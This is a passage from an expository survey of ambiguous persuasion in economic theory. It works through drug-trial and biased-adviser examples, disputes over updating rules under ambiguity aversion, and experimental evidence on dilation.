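In Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, the sender can always merge messages that lead to the same action. If the company merges L with L\* in the three-drug example with α = 0.9, the merged message has probability 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 under both ρ₁ and ρ₂. The probability that this message arrives and the new drug is good is 0.0125 under both. The two experiments therefore give the same posterior, 0.0125/0.35 = 1/28, which is far below 1/4, so the physician prescribes the generic. Before the merger, the physician prescribed the old drug after either message. The company's payoff falls from 0.65 to 0.65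 − 0.35 = 0.3, less than it would get from the best single experiment.

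## Two applications of the 2019 model and the cost to the receiver

The drug company can win every prescription because its own drug is also the physician's safest choice. Beauchêne and colleagues extend this to any finite number of states and actions. Write v for the sender's payoff and u for the receiver's, and suppose that some action â meets two conditions:

- In every state, the sender likes â at least as much as any other action: v(â, ω) ≥ v(a, ω) for all a and ω.
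- No action has a better worst case for the receiver: min over ω of u(â, ω) ≥ min over ω of u(a, ω) for all a.

The sender then has an ambiguous experiment after which the receiver always takes â. It needs as many messages, and as many experiments, as there are states. Each experiment reveals the state, but each uses a different key. With three states and the messages x, y and z, the keys could be these:

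| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | x | y | z |
| Experiment 2 | y | z | x |
| Experiment 3 | z | x | y |

Message x means state 1 under experiment 1, state 3 under experiment 2 and state 2 under experiment 3. Messages y and z leave the receiver in the same position. The worst case for any action is therefore its lowest payoff in any state, and â has the highest such payoff. All the messages are synonyms from the start, so the sender faces no ambiguity about what the receiver will do.

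A single experiment can't achieve this if the receiver would choose something else without evidence, because its posteriors must average to the prior.

The two-drug example meets both conditions. The company prefers the brand in either state, and the physician's lowest payoff is 1 from the brand and 0 from the generic. The three-drug example fails the second condition because the new drug can give the physician −1, while the old drug always gives 2. The company could therefore get only 2/3 in that example, rather than 1.

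The result holds for any prior that gives every state positive probability, which makes the prediction hard to believe in extreme cases. Suppose the generic is ineffective with probability 0.01 instead of 1/2. The best single experiment now leads to the prescription with probability 0.01/(2/3), or 1.5 percent. The ambiguous experiment still leads to it every time, even though the physician expected a payoff of 2.97 from the generic before reading the trial and accepts 1 afterwards.

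The second condition also compares only single actions. Suppose the company most wants to sell the old drug, and this drug is worth 1/2 to the physician in both states instead of 2. Its worst case is still the best of the three, but a coin toss between the generic and the new drug is worth 1 in either state. A physician who can randomise after the message would toss the coin, so â must also beat lotteries. The two-drug example satisfies this stricter condition.

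### A biased adviser

Beauchêne and colleagues also study a problem where the sender's favourite action changes with the state. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel made it standard in 1982. The state ω is uniform between 0 and 1, the action a can be any number, and the payoffs are

sender: −(a − ω)²  receiver: −(a − ω − b)².

The sender wants the action to equal the state ω, while the receiver wants it higher by a fixed bias b > 0. For example, the sender could be an adviser who wants a project's budget to be ω, and the receiver a manager who always wants to spend b more.

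With a single experiment, the receiver responds to message m with E(ω|m) + b, the expected state plus the bias. The sender's expected loss is then

E[(E(ω|m) + b − ω)²] = (average variance of ω after the message) + b².

The cross term vanishes because the receiver's estimate of ω is right on average after each message. The sender's disclosure does not affect b², and full disclosure cuts the variance to zero. A Bayesian sender therefore reveals everything, despite the conflict of interest, and loses b².

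To do better, the sender has to shift the receiver's action downward. Beauchêne and colleagues consider simple ambiguous experiments, a construction borrowed from work on communication without commitment. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and splits each interval into a lower and an upper part. Each interval has its own two messages, A and B. Under experiment 1, A means the lower part and B means the upper part. Under experiment 2, the meanings are switched. The receiver therefore learns the interval from the message, but not which part of it.

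Take an interval from 0 to l with the cut at c, and write the receiver's action as x + b, so that x acts as a guess at the state. The receiver's expected loss is

- x² − cx + c²/3 if the state is uniform on the lower part,
- x² − (c + l)x + (c² + cl + l²)/3 if it is uniform on the upper part.

These are equal at x = (l + c)/3. For lower x, the upper part is the worse case, and raising x reduces the loss. For higher x, the lower part is the worse case, and raising x increases the loss. So the maxmin receiver chooses (l + c)/3 + b.

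A Bayesian who knew only the interval would choose l/2 + b. The ambiguous message brings the action down by l/6 when c = 0, which is the largest shift possible, since the receiver then has to allow for the state lying at the very bottom of the interval. Beauchêne and colleagues, following earlier work, call this maximum ambiguity. The sender's average loss over the interval is

l²/12 + (b − l/6)² = l²/9 − bl/3 + b².

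The term l²/12 is the loss from telling the receiver only the interval, and (b − l/6)² is the loss from the remaining bias. The total loss is smallest at l = 3b/2, where it equals 3b²/4, a quarter less than under full disclosure. A cut above zero would help only in an interval longer than 6b, where the full shift of l/6 would exceed b. The sender's loss on such an interval is at least 3b², so the best design never includes one.

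Since 3b/2 is the best length for any interval, the sender makes every interval that long whenever 2/(3b) is a whole number. If it isn't, the intervals should still be equal. An interval's contribution to the total loss is convex in its length once the length exceeds b, so equalizing two intervals longer than b reduces the loss. Beauchêne and colleagues show that merging or lengthening any interval shorter than b also reduces it.

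For b = 1/6, the best design has four intervals of length 1/4. In the lowest interval, the receiver chooses 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, while a Bayesian who knew the interval would choose 7/24. The table gives both players' expected losses for b = 1/6.

| Evidence | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1111 | 0.0833 |
| 1 ambiguous interval | 0.0833 | 0.1111 |
| 2 ambiguous intervals | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
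| 3 ambiguous intervals | 0.0216 | 0.0123 |
| 4 ambiguous intervals | 0.0208 | 0.0069 |
| 5 ambiguous intervals | 0.0211 | 0.0044 |
| Full disclosure | 0.0278 | 0 |

The sender's loss falls from 1/36 to arbitrarily close to 1/48. It cannot reach 1/48 because at c = 0 each experiment would send one of its two messages with probability zero, and common support would fail. A small positive c avoids this, but again only because full Bayesian updating ignores how likely each experiment was to send the message.

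The best simple experiment is also far from the best ambiguous experiment. Suppose experiment 1 reveals the state exactly, and the sender pairs each state ω above 2b with a companion posterior that places the state at ω − 2b. The receiver then wants ω + b under one experiment and ω − b under the other, and hedges by choosing ω, the sender's favourite action. For states below 2b, the companion can place the state at 0, so the receiver chooses b + ω/2 and the sender loses (b − ω/2)². The sender's average loss is 2b³/3, and by the value theorem the sender can get as close to this as it likes. At b = 1/6 this loss is 1/324, about 15 percent of the loss from the best simple experiment. Equal intervals are easy to describe and to solve by hand, but they understate how much the sender can gain in the 2019 model.

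### Would the receiver listen?

In the two-drug example, the ambiguous trial lowers the physician's payoff from 3/2 to 1, so the physician would give up as much as 1/2 in payoff to avoid reading it. The physician can't avoid the loss by planning to ignore the trial, as a Bayesian could, because after either message the physician would no longer want to follow the plan. Pahlke (2019), in *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion*, points out that the receiver's strategy in the 2019 model is in general not optimal ex ante.

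The harm to the receiver varies a good deal between examples. The table compares the receiver's expected payoff without evidence, with the sender's best single experiment, and with the ambiguous experiments described so far.

| Example | No evidence | Best single experiment | Ambiguous experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Three drugs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Biased adviser, b = 1/6 | −1/12 | 0 | −1/144 |

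Beauchêne and colleagues ask what the sender can still gain if the receiver may refuse to listen. Their participation constraint requires the receiver's payoff from listening, calculated before the message arrives, to be at least the payoff without evidence. This assumes the receiver foresees how they will react to an ambiguous message and can avoid seeing it.

For the two-drug company, this constraint wipes out the whole gain. Under any one experiment, let e be the probability that the generic is effective and the physician prescribes the brand, and let i be the probability that the generic is ineffective and the physician prescribes the brand. The physician's expected payoff is

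e + i + 3(1/2 − e) = 3/2 + i − 2e.

For this to be at least 3/2, e can't exceed i/2. Since i is at most 1/2, e is at most 1/4, and the brand's total probability is at most 3/4. This upper bound equals the Bayesian benchmark and now applies to every experiment in the set.

The constraint does not reduce the three-drug company's payoff. After the low message the physician prescribes the old drug, which is worth 2 and is also the choice the physician would make without evidence. After the high message the new drug is worth 4 × 3/4 − 1 = 2. The company's payoff rises from 1/2 to almost 2/3, while the physician's stays at 2. The physician would do better knowing that experiment 1 was in use, because the low message would then mean that the new drug is certainly poor. Prescribing the generic after that message, which arrives a third of the time, would be worth 3.

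Beauchêne and colleagues generalise from cases like this one. They call a message value-increasing if, after receiving it, the receiver either takes the default action or has no posterior at which the default would be strictly best. A receiver who gets only such messages can't be made worse off by listening, and the sender can do the usual calculation using only these messages.

A different remedy is for the sender to use the ambiguous experiment with a small known probability and the best single experiment otherwise. Each experiment has its own messages, so the receiver can tell which one was used. Both players' payoffs are then weighted averages of their payoffs from the two experiments. If the receiver strictly gains from the best single experiment, a small enough probability of the ambiguous one preserves some of that gain and still benefits the sender. The two-drug physician gains nothing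 from the best single experiment, so any positive probability of the ambiguous one takes the physician's payoff below 3/2.

A sender who speaks to the public may need evidence that harms no listener, whatever their payoffs, but can still gain under this requirement. Beauchêne and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states and a receiver who switches actions when the probability of the high state reaches 1/3 and again at 2/3. The three actions, from lowest to highest, are worth −1, 0 and 1 to the sender, and the Bayesian benchmark is 1/2.

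With probability 2/3, the sender runs an unambiguous experiment with posteriors of 0 and 2/3. Otherwise it runs an ambiguous one, whose low message produces the posteriors 1/6 and 1/3 and whose high message produces 2/3. A listener can lose only after the ambiguous low message. That message arrives with probability at most 1/6, while the message that reveals the low state arrives with probability 1/6, and any listener gains at least as much from the revealing message as they can lose from the ambiguous one. By hedging with synonyms, the sender gets close to 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. If only this receiver has to be willing to listen, the sender can get 3/4 with value-increasing messages.

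The biased adviser satisfies the participation constraint with two or more intervals, because the receiver's loss is l²/9 and the loss without evidence is 1/12. When b is above 1/2, the sender would prefer a single interval, which tells the receiver nothing and only creates ambiguity. The receiver would refuse that but accept two intervals, which can be better for the sender than full disclosure. This contradicts an appendix to "Ambiguous Persuasion", which concludes that the sender must then disclose everything. At b = 0.6, the formula above gives the sender a loss of 0.271 with one interval, 0.288 with two and 0.36 with full disclosure.

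### Ambiguous talk without commitment

A receiver who would otherwise get full disclosure can only lose from ambiguity. The comparison changes when the sender can't commit to disclosure. *Endogenous Ambiguity in Cheap Talk* (Kellner and Le Quement, 2017) studies a sender who already knows the state and can send any message. The sender wants ω + b and the receiver wants ω, the reverse of the adviser's problem.

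If this sender tried to report the state exactly, the sender would benefit from exaggerating. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender can credibly report only which interval the state is in, and that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so that a sender on the boundary is indifferent between the two reports. At b = 1/18, the most informative equilibrium has three intervals, with lengths 1/9, 1/3 and 5/9. The top interval covers more than half the range, so reporting it gives the receiver very little information. Once b reaches 1/4, no informative equilibrium exists.

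In Kellner and Le Quement's model, the sender privately draws a ball from an Ellsberg urn and uses its colour to decide which of two messages stands for the lower part of an interval. When the interval is cut near the top, the maxmin receiver's action moves up, toward the sender's favourite. Because only the sender sees the ball, the receiver has to trust the sender to follow this rule. In equilibrium both messages lead to the same action, so the sender is indifferent between following the rule and departing from it.

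The upward shift makes the receiver act as if the conflict with the sender were smaller, so the intervals can be closer to equal. For b = 1/18, three equal intervals become possible. The table compares this with the case of an adviser who can commit, with losses in thousandths.

| Sender with b = 1/18 | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment, 3 unequal intervals, no ambiguity | 20.6 | 17.5 |
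| No commitment, 3 equal intervals, ambiguity | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| Commitment, full disclosure | 3.1 | 0 |
| Commitment, 12 equal intervals, ambiguity | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Without commitment, ambiguity more than halves the sender's loss and reduces the receiver's by almost a third. With commitment, ambiguity makes the sender better off and the receiver worse off.

Kellner and Le Quement prove that every informative equilibrium without ambiguity has an ambiguous counterpart that both players prefer. Let the ambiguity shift the receiver's action up by ε in each of N intervals. The intervals are then those of a sender with bias b − ε, and the receiver's loss is

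1/(12N²) + (b − ε)²(N² − 1)/3 + ε².

The last term is the loss from responding badly to the sender's report. For small ε it is tiny compared with the fall in the middle term, which measures how uneven the intervals are. The receiver would do still better by keeping these intervals and choosing each midpoint, but if the sender expected that, the intervals would no longer be an equilibrium. Kellner and Le Quement compare this to delegation, where a receiver who doesn't mind ambiguity would rather let someone who dislikes it make the decision.

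Their result doesn't depend on complete ignorance about the urn. If the share of one colour lies between a quarter and three quarters, the receiver responds the same way to any cut between the midpoint and about 82 percent of the way up the interval. Ambiguity can also make communication possible when it otherwise wouldn't be. For b between 1/4 and about 0.28, where ordinary talk is uninformative, some ambiguous equilibrium makes both players better off than silence, and for b up to 1/3 some equilibrium makes the sender better off than silence.

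An ambiguous equilibrium can hurt the receiver. In one, the sender uses a single interval, so the messages carry no information and only push the action up. The receiver loses, and the sender gains if the push isn't too strong, as with the biased adviser's single interval. A receiver who can decline to listen rules out this equilibrium, but not the ones that both players prefer.

A companion paper, *Modes of ambiguous communication* (Kellner and Le Quement, 2017), assumes that the probabilities of two states are already ambiguous before the sender sends a message. The sender often randomises, with known odds, between messages that lead to different actions, and may need more than two messages even though the receiver has only two actions. This randomising protects the sender from the existing ambiguity, whereas the urn creates ambiguity for the receiver to hedge against.

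## The dispute over how the receiver updates, 2018 to 2023

In the two-drug example, the company wins every prescription only because the physician abandons the plan that looked best beforehand, which was to prescribe the generic whatever the trial reported. The company's extra gain depends on the physician doing this, and economists disagree about whether a cautious person would.

### Two answers from the same preferences

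An ex-ante plan specifies an action for each message. In the company's ambiguous experiment with the swapped labels, the physician therefore has four plans, excluding lotteries. The table gives the physician's expected payoff from each.

| Plan | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic after both messages | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Brand after both messages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
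| Generic after e, brand after i | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Brand after e, generic after i | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |

The best plan is to prescribe the generic after both messages. Lotteries don't help, because no plan can have a worst case above 3/2 when none averages more than 3/2 across the two experiments.

Under full Bayesian updating, the physician drops this plan after either message and prescribes the brand, even though always prescribing the brand gives a lower expected payoff under both experiments.

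The two evaluations of "always generic" differ in where the minimum is taken:

- before the message: min { ½ × 3 + ½ × 0, ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 } = 3/2
- after each message: ½ × min {3, 0} + ½ × min {0, 3} = 0

Under experiment 1, message i is bad news about the generic and message e is good news, while under experiment 2 their meanings are reversed. Before the message arrives, the two possible experiments hedge each other, as the red and black bets on Ellsberg's urn do. Once i arrives, the physician considers only what can happen after i, so the hedge no longer works. This is the most extreme form of dilation, as in the example of the two coin tosses.

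A Bayesian never has this problem, because expected utility satisfies Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If two plans prescribe the same action after message e, their ranking should not depend on what that shared action is. The physician's preferences violate this principle. If the shared action after e is the generic, prescribing the generic after i is worth 3/2 and prescribing the brand is worth 1/2. If the shared action is the brand, the generic after i is worth 1/2 and the brand is worth 1. So the best action after i depends on what the physician would have done after e. Preferences that violate the principle lead to dynamic inconsistency, as Siniscalchi (2011) explains in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*. The responses to the 2019 model differ mainly in what they give up to avoid or accommodate this inconsistency.

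### Restricting the sender

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a condition under which a maxmin chooser can use full Bayesian updating and still follow the best plan. Each experiment, combined with the prior, gives a joint distribution of states and messages. One can split that distribution into the probability of each message, τ(m), and the posterior after each message. A set of such distributions is rectangular if it contains every recombination of these parts: take the message probabilities from any member, take the posterior after each message from any member (a different one each time, if you like), and the result must also belong to the set. The value of a plan f is then

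min over τ of Σ τ(m) × [ min over μ in Pₘ of the expected payoff from f(m) under μ ],

where the sum runs over messages. The inner minimum is exactly what the receiver looks at after message m. An action that raises it cannot lower the value of the whole plan, so the plan and the interim choice agree.

Beauchêne and colleagues considered a sender restricted to rectangular ambiguous experiments. Such a sender gains nothing from ambiguity, because each message can lead to only one posterior. Both players know the prior, so the posteriors must average to it in every member of the set. If message m could lead to two different posteriors, μ and μ′, rectangularity would allow μ′ to replace μ with everything else unchanged. This would change the average by τ(m)(μ′ − μ), where τ(m) is the probability of m. That change is not zero, so the new distribution would contradict the prior.

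Some ambiguity can remain about how often each message arrives. With a prior of 1/2 and three messages that lead to posteriors of 0, 1/2 and 1, one experiment could send them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. This ambiguity doesn't help a maxmin sender, because the receiver reacts to each message in the same way under both experiments, and the sender gets the lower of the two payoffs, which it could get by using only the experiment that yields it.

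This shows what happens under the restriction, but not why a sender would accept it. Nothing in the game stops the company from commissioning a trial with swapped labels, and Cheng objects that the restriction constrains the sender even though the inconsistency is the receiver's. Beauchêne and colleagues suggest that a sender who speaks to a mixed public might want evidence to which every conceivable listener responds consistently. They also call the condition strong, because it covers all those listeners and even actions that the actual receiver never takes.

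They therefore try a weaker pair of conditions. First, the set need only contain the recombinations that do average to the prior. Second, the receiver's range of beliefs after each message must include one at which a Bayesian would take the same action as the maxmin receiver, and it must be possible to choose these beliefs so that they average to the prior. An ambiguous experiment that meets both conditions is still worth no more to the sender than Bayesian persuasion. The swapped labels fail the second condition, because a Bayesian physician prescribes the brand only if the generic is ineffective with probability 2/3 or more, and two beliefs of at least 2/3 cannot average to 1/2.

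Hanany and Klibanoff (2009), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, attribute the need for rectangularity to the strength of Epstein and Schneider's consistency requirement. The requirement would reduce maxmin preferences to expected utility if it applied to all events, so Epstein and Schneider limited the events on which people may update. When the prior over the states is known, as in the persuasion game, that limit allows hardly any ambiguity.

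### Enlarging the receiver's beliefs

Pahlke changes the beliefs the receiver holds before the message and places no restrictions on the sender. The receiver starts with the rectangular hull of the original set of beliefs, which is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. With these beliefs, the receiver's interim choices also form the best ex-ante plan, so the 2019 equilibrium remains an equilibrium and the sender keeps the whole gain.

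In the drug example, each message has probability 1/2 under both experiments. The hull includes the combination of the posterior after i from experiment 1 and the posterior after e from experiment 2. Under both posteriors, the generic is certainly ineffective. Before reading any message, the physician must therefore consider it possible that the generic never works. This makes "always generic" worth 0, while "always brand" is worth 1, so the physician plans to prescribe the brand.

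Cheng objects that this preference differs from the one in the problem. The physician knows that the generic works with probability 1/2 and would prescribe it if there were no trial. The objection is hard to escape because a rectangular set that respects a known prior has only one posterior after each message. A rectangular hull with several posteriors after a message must therefore include distributions that contradict the prior.

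Cheng describes Pahlke's beliefs as allowing a correlation between the state and the experiment that produces the message. A physician could reasonably suspect such a correlation, for instance if the third party knew something about the generic. In the drug example, that suspicion alone wouldn't help the company, because always prescribing the generic is worth 3/2 as long as it works half the time, whatever message accompanies each state. Pahlke identifies beliefs under which the receiver's conduct is consistent, but it's hard to see why a receiver who accepts the announced prior would hold them.

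### Updating that respects the plan

Another response keeps the sender's freedom and the receiver's original beliefs but changes the updating rule. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) apply Bayes' rule to only a subset of the distributions, chosen so that the plan that was best before the message remains best after it. Their rules were the first to reconcile Ellsberg-type behaviour with dynamic consistency after every event with positive probability.

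In the drug example, the physician considers the two experiments and all mixtures of them. Let w be the weight on experiment 1. After message i, the generic is ineffective with probability w, so it remains the better choice only if w is at most 2/3. To carry out the plan after i, the physician must discard every mixture with w above 2/3. After message e, the generic is ineffective with probability 1 − w, so the physician must discard every mixture with w below 1/3. A physician who kept only the even mixture, w = 1/2, would satisfy both requirements and treat either message as uninformative.

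Hanany and Klibanoff let the selection depend on the preferences, the available options and the plan the person chose, as well as on the message. Suppose an insurer insists on the brand after message e. The physician's best plan is then to prescribe the brand after i as well, which is worth 1 instead of 1/2. When i arrives, the physician has to prefer the brand, and so must keep some mixture with w of at least 2/3. The message, the prior and the two drugs on offer after i are the same as before, and the only change is to the action after e, which did not happen.

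This violates consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Someone holding report i may reasonably ask why an insurer's rule about report e should matter. The reply is that the plan hedges across both messages, and a physician who abandons it does worse on average under either experiment. Both positions are reasonable, but the physician's preferences violate the sure-thing principle, so the physician cannot satisfy consequentialism and also always keep to the plan.

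A rule that depends on the whole decision problem might also be too complicated to use. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide concise, easy-to-apply algorithms for the maxmin case. These make the rule practical for an economist solving a model, but they provide little evidence about whether people reason this way. Cheng and colleagues later let the receiver update with a single "effective" distribution that supports the plan.

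### Binding oneself to the plan

One can also accept that the physician's preferences change and ask what a physician who foresees this would do. In consistent planning, which the economist Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s, a person predicts their later choices and picks the best plan that they will actually carry out. Economists usually describe this as a game between a person's earlier and later selves. Siniscalchi shows that assumptions about how a person ranks whole decision trees, including trees that remove later options, are enough to characterise consistent planning without this game.

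Beauchêne and colleagues apply consistent planning to the sender. The company foresees what the physician will do after each message and chooses its experiment accordingly. A physician with the same foresight would see that reading the trial leads to prescribing the brand, and would value anything that prevented the switch. Before the message, a binding rule to prescribe the generic would be worth 1/2 to the physician, the same as not reading the trial.

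In an early version of the paper, Cheng argues that allowing the receiver to make such a commitment is as reasonable as allowing the sender to commit to an experiment, which the theory already does. The receiver can then keep full Bayesian updating but not act on it. The receiver's commitment is harder to arrange, however. A regulator can hold a company to its trial design, but a physician who wants to be held to a prescribing rule needs a hospital or an insurer to enforce it, and must set this up after learning the design and before seeing the result. Where such arrangements exist, it is natural to model the receiver as following an ex-ante plan, and under that assumption, Cheng proves that a maxmin sender gains nothing from ambiguity.

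### Updating by likelihood

Full Bayesian updating ignores how likely each experiment was to send the observed message. Maximum likelihood updating, at the other extreme, applies Bayes' rule only to the distributions that gave that message the highest probability. Cheng points to two studies of ambiguous persuasion with other updating rules: Cheng's own 2019 paper on relative maximum likelihood, a rule between the two extremes, and R. Tang's *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information* from 2020. In both, the receiver still chooses after the message, and the predicted outcome depends heavily on the rule.

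In the 2019 model's two-drug example, both messages have probability 1/2 under both experiments, so maximum likelihood rules out neither experiment and the company still wins every prescription. In the three-drug example, with α = 0.99, the company would lose the sale after both L and L\* under maximum likelihood, and its payoff would fall from 0.665 to 0.33, below the Bayesian benchmark.

But the company can adapt by setting α to 3/5, so that L and L\* each have probability 0.2 under both new experiments. The physician then has no reason to discard either posterior and prescribes the old drug. The company gets 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.6, which preserves more than half of the original gain. The likelihoods must be exactly equal, because any difference leaves the physician with a single posterior.

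The biased adviser does even better against a receiver who uses maximum likelihood. Suppose the adviser cuts each interval just above its midpoint. Each message is then slightly more likely under the experiment in which it stands for the lower part, so the receiver keeps only that experiment and acts as if the state were certainly in the lower part. This moves the receiver's action down by almost a quarter of the interval's length, compared with at most a sixth under full Bayesian updating. With b = 1/6 and four intervals, the adviser's loss falls from 0.0208 to close to 0.0161. Taking likelihood into account therefore doesn't reliably protect the receiver.

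### A laboratory test of dilation

These arguments start from different ideas of what a reasonable person would do. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, studied what people actually do, with an almost direct test of the swapped-label device. In four sessions at Princeton in February 2019, 91 undergraduates put a cash value on bets that paid $20 if a ball drawn from an urn had the colour they chose. They marked the point on a price list, between $0 and $20, at which they would rather have the cash than the bet.

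One kind of urn was risky, with 50 balls of each colour. The other was ambiguous, with 100 balls in unknown proportions. For each kind, the subjects answered three questions:

- They valued the bet with no further information.
- They valued a similar bet after a message about the colour of the ball. The computer had also drawn a chip from a bag of 100 chips in two colours and unknown proportions. If the chip had one colour, the message was true; if it had the other, the message named the wrong colour. Subjects clicked to acknowledge the message and then chose which colour to bet on.
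- They chose between no message and a message combined with a change in the $20 prize of anywhere from −$5 to +$5, which measured how much they wanted the message or wanted to avoid it. They then valued the bet.

Every question used new urns, bags and colours, so subjects could not easily hedge one answer with another. Some subjects answered the questions about risky urns first, and others started with the ambiguous urns. Subjects received $25 in fixed fees plus a payment determined by one of the six questions, picked at random. Average earnings were $35.20.

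The risky urn, where each colour has a known probability of 1/2 before the message, gives the sharp test. Suppose a subject thinks the chance that the message is true lies between 0.2 and 0.8. After either message, the probability of each colour then ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. For a maxmin subject who cares only about expected dollars, the value of the bet drops from $10 to $4. Maximum likelihood updating predicts the same drop, because each message has probability 1/2 however reliable it is. An ambiguity-averse subject should therefore value the bet less after any message and pay to avoid hearing one. A subject who likes ambiguity should do the opposite, and one who is neutral should not react.

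Shishkin and Ortoleva classified the subjects by comparing how much they valued the risky and ambiguous urns without information. They dropped two people who repeatedly gave answers that made no sense, such as preferring a bet on $20 to $20 in cash. The table shows how the remaining 89 changed their value for the risky bet after a message.

| | Averse (35 subjects) | Neutral (37) | Seeking (17) |
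|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | lower | no change | higher |
| Median change | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Mean change | −$0.56 | $0.60 | $2.20 |
| Lower value | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Exactly the same value | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Higher value | 11% | 30% | 59% |

Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects didn't react. The share with no reaction rises to 69 percent if we include answers that the gaps between amounts on the price list could explain. Among subjects who saw the risky urns before the ambiguous ones, 52 percent gave exactly the same value and 39 percent a lower one. Subjects who were more averse to ambiguity were no more likely to react. A simple regression linked the degree of aversion to how far the value fell, but the link disappeared when two outliers were removed. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) report the same overall pattern in the published article.

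Noise in the first valuation could be a problem because it affects both the measure of aversion and the measured change. For the averse group, however, noise would tend to produce the predicted fall, so the absence of a fall is more striking. A complicated message should also have lowered this group's valuations, because people who dislike ambiguity tend to dislike complicated bets too.

With ambiguous urns, 34 percent of the ambiguity-averse subjects valued the bet more after a message and 17 percent valued it less, while 59 percent of the ambiguity-seeking subjects valued it less. Neither updating rule makes a firm prediction here, because the message can remove the ambiguity. If a subject thinks the message is reliable when the urn has few red balls and unreliable when it has many, the message "red" can bring the probability back to 1/2 in both cases. These changes in valuation also show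 that at least some subjects paid attention to the messages.

### Do people follow their plans?

Cheng reads the study as evidence that most people choose what was best ex ante. The first version of the no-gain paper (2020) calls the study strong support for dynamically consistent updating. The 2025 version says more cautiously that a sender facing such people might fail to realise the gains in the 2019 model, or even do worse than with an ordinary experiment.

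The evidence fits the cautious version better. Full Bayesian updating predicts that ambiguity-averse subjects will value the bet less, but only 11 of the 35 did, and 20 didn't react at all. A drug company that relied on swapped labels would probably lose many of the prescriptions that the 2019 model predicts. This evidence comes only from the averse group, since both theories predict no change for neutral subjects and a rise for ambiguity-seeking ones. The task also differed a little from persuasion, because a computer following a fixed rule produced the message and no one in the room stood to gain from the subject's choice.

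It is harder to say what the 20 were thinking. Dynamically consistent updating is one possible explanation, because the best plan for an ambiguity-averse subject is to pick a colour in advance and ignore the message. Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two others. One is proxy updating, a rule that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer designed in 2018 to exclude cases where all news is bad news. Its exact formula doesn't cover the risky urn, but the results fit its motivation. The other is that people first judge whether a source of information would hurt them, ignore it if so, and otherwise update in one of the standard ways.

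The difference would matter to a sender. A receiver who ignores only harmful information would ignore the drug company's trial but listen to the biased adviser, whose ambiguous intervals leave the receiver better off than no evidence. The adviser would then keep its gain over full disclosure, which it would lose against a receiver who follows the best ex-ante plan. The laboratory task can't distinguish the two types of subject, because both would disregard the message it used.

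The subjects' willingness to pay for a message doesn't settle the dispute either. A person who expects to follow the best plan has no reason to avoid a message, and 51 percent of the ambiguity-averse subjects did value it at zero. Another 37 percent gave it a negative value, as full Bayesian updating predicts. But ambiguity can't explain why 43 percent of the ambiguity-neutral subjects also gave it a negative value, though some people may just have wanted a simpler question.

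In 2012, Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort directly tested whether people stick to their plans (dynamic consistency) and whether they disregard what can no longer happen (consequentialism). Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested the same two principles in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020). Both studies found more support for consequentialism, as Shishkin and Ortoleva acknowledge. If most people are consequentialists but still don't react to a message of unknown truthfulness, then selective inattention or a different updating rule explains the Princeton results better than loyalty to a plan does.

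### Other evidence on ambiguous signals

Several studies have looked at ambiguous signals but have not tested dilation itself. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) examines people's attitudes to signals that are always informative but whose accuracy they don't know. Subjects departed further from Bayes' rule with these signals than with signals of known accuracy. In 2019, Yucheng Liang compared ambiguous signals with simple ones of the same average accuracy and found that people react too little to the ambiguous ones, especially when the news is good. A general tendency to underreact would also help explain why the Princeton subjects kept their valuations.

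In *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) found that making language ambiguous had a significant effect on some subjects, a result more encouraging for the theory. In an earlier version of the study, which used three messages, one of them clearly informative, reactions varied with subjects' attitudes to ambiguity. However, subjects reacted in much the same way when the reliability of the messages depended on a lottery with known odds, so part of the effect may come from complexity.

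Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, return to dilation with a different kind of information. In their first study, 66 students at Keiai University in Japan valued a bet on an ambiguous urn, then valued it again while imagining that someone had drawn a blue or a white ball and put it back. In theory, the subjects who dislike the ambiguous urn most should also lower their valuation most after a draw. Wada and Kato found the reverse. They found the same in a second study, where they built the urn in front of 41 subjects and made real draws. Only one subject said that the first draw made prediction harder, but nine said so after the second, which Wada and Kato take as an indirect sign of dilation.

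The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Wada and Kato's measure of ambiguity aversion compares the ambiguous urn with a risky one, and their measure of the reaction compares the ambiguous urn after a draw with the same urn before it. If a subject overvalues the ambiguous urn before the draw, the first measure goes up and the second goes down, so noise alone can create a negative relationship. In the second study, they also compared the original measure of aversion with the change between the first and second draws. These two measures share no valuation, and the relationship between them was not significant (p = 0.65). Many subjects also thought a white ball was more likely after a blue one, a common mistake about random draws that is unrelated to caution.

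The clearest evidence that ambiguity can make people avoid information comes from messages whose meaning is plain. For example, tossing a coin to choose between the red and black bets on Ellsberg's urn hedges against the ambiguity, and learning how the coin landed removes the hedge. In *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023) found that people put a negative value on information that destroys a hedge, and that this value is related to how much they dislike ambiguity. They did not reproduce the result with information of ambiguous reliability, the kind that the drug company would use.

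## The ex-ante analysis and the no-gain theorem, 2020 to 2025

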